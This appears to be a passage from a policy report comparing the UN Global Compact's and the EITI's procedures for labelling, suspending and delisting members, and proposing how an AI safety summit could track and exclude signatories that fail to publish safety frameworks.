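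Each year, a company in the UN Global Compact must submit a statement of support from its chief executive and either a questionnaire or a sustainability report. The Compact's *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide* gives the current dates. A company that missed the 31 July 2026 deadline became "non-communicating" on the Compact's website the next day. It can regain active status by filing before the end of December. Otherwise, the Compact removes it on 1 January 2027. The Compact publishes the names of removed companies and lets them reapply.

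The UN Global Compact handles accusations of serious misconduct more slowly. Under its *Integrity Measures Policy*, last updated in March 2024, the Compact's office first filters out frivolous complaints and then asks the company for written comments. If the company refuses to discuss the matter for two months, the office may label it non-communicating, and the company then also loses the right to use the Compact's name and logo. The office can offer advice, bring in a local network of members or refer the case to the Compact's board. Removal is a last resort, normally used when the company has admitted the abuse or a court has found it guilty. The office may also remove a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation.

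A summit host would also do well to separate simple factual questions from disputes about interpretation. An official can check in ten minutes whether Zhipu has published a framework. The dispute over whether Google disclosed enough about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and soon enough, is about what the Seoul text means, and Google should have a chance to reply before any government rules on it.

The Compact used to have a middle step. Companies that went without reporting for long enough became "inactive" and could not take part in its events, according to CSRwire, a news service on corporate responsibility. A host would be doing something close to this by withholding access to a closed session. The Compact's office also acknowledged that a company without a report might still be following the principles, and MiniMax may be a similar case.

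The Compact introduced its integrity measures in 2004 but removed nobody until January 2008, when it removed 394 companies at once, CSRwire reported. It expelled 657 in 2014 but kept growing. In the second half of that year, 729 companies joined and it expelled 372, about 10% of the participants whose reports were due, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*.

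By about 2024, the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 16,141 names, not all of them companies. Rasche (2016) calculated that the Compact had apparently removed more than 2,300 charities, associations and other non-business members in a single month, almost 43% of the total, for failing to report.

There is less evidence about whether the threat changes what companies do. On 22 August 2026, three weeks after the deadline, the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* listed 4,923 names. By 3 September it listed 4,715. Most of the 208 participants no longer listed probably filed late. The public label may have prompted some of them, but others would have filed late anyway.

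*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* analysed 15,853 active and delisted business participants from 2000 to 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones, and late joiners more likely than early ones. Companies were less likely to leave if their country had a local network of members. These findings are about which companies leave, so they do not show whether removal makes a company behave better or worse afterwards.

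The finding about local networks is the most useful for a summit host, although the networks may be stronger in countries where companies were already keen. A Chinese organisation that knows both the Seoul text and the domestic rules, such as Concordia AI, could help Zhipu or 01.AI prepare a framework. It could also tell the host early if a ministry was delaying the work.

The comparison has limits. Few people notice when the Compact removes a small packaging company, but removing one of 20 well-known AI developers would make international news. The Compact also rewards filing a report more than doing what the report describes, so a summit that copied it without a checklist would collect many frameworks with little substance.

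### How the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative suspends countries

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) deals with governments, which makes it a better guide to the diplomatic risks. More than 50 countries have joined and agreed to disclose what oil, gas and mining companies pay them. The EITI has a permanent secretariat in Oslo and a board of governments, companies and civil society groups. It assesses each country against a common standard in a process called validation. The board can then set a date for corrections, suspend a country that reports late or makes too little progress, and eventually remove it. The board can also suspend a country during a political crisis, as it did with Myanmar after the 2021 military coup.

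The EITI has acted against far fewer members than the Compact because its members are countries, and each case is a diplomatic event. Azerbaijan left within days after the board suspended it in March 2017 over restrictions on civil society groups. Gabon, which the board removed in 2013, rejoined in 2021. A well-known Chinese developer could react either way, and Beijing's attitude might matter more than the company's own.

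Most research on the EITI is about whether joining it reduces corruption or improves government, and the results are mixed. The effect of suspension on a country's later behaviour is much less clear. Gabon's return after eight years suggests that removal need not be permanent, but that is a long time to wait for a safety framework.

### What a summit could copy

A summit without a permanent secretariat could copy most of the Compact's reporting procedure, which needs a web page, a calendar and someone to send reminders, but not the EITI's validation, which needs expert staff and a board that meets regularly. The table shows how the reporting procedure might work for Geneva, using the example timetable for the closed session and illustrative dates for the summit.

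| Step | UN Global Compact, 2026 reports | Possible summit version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reporting opens on 1 April | Host writes to all signatories on 15 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 31 July | 30 April, with corrections until 28 May |
| First consequence | "Non-communicating" label on 1 August | Public note and no place in the closed session, from 7 June |
| Last chance | 31 December | 31 December 2027 |
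| Removal | 1 January 2027 | Move to a list of former signatories on 1 January 2028 |
| Return | New application with an up-to-date report | Publication of a framework that passes the checklist |

The label and the removal should follow automatically from the dates, because an official who only has to follow a schedule is under less pressure from a company, an embassy or a minister than one who has to make a decision. The route back matters as much, because it gives an excluded company a reason to keep working on its framework and lets the host describe the exclusion as temporary.

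Somebody has to maintain the list between summits. The UK has the expertise, but it has joined the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and Beijing may not regard it as neutral. The OECD has permanent staff and an online tool to which developers can upload reports on their safety work. According to MLex, the OECD launched the tool with support from several Seoul signatories, including OpenAI and Google, on the day MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list. However, the tool follows a G7 code of conduct, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7. A UN body would suit China better, but its member states might block any criticism of their own companies.

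RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* discusses a proposal to divide future summits into two tracks, one on frontier AI governance. If the same officials ran that track every year, they could also maintain the list. No host has adopted the idea yet.

For 2027, the informal troika of past, present and future hosts seems the most practical choice. The Swiss could keep the list on the summit's website, using METR's tracker as a first source of evidence, and the UK could link to it from its own page. Switzerland would still be in the troika in 2028 as the previous host, so its officials could check the Technology Innovation Institute's framework. The United Arab Emirates would then not have to judge its own research centre. The three governments would need to agree on this before Geneva, while the Emirati hosts still have time to ask the institute to publish.
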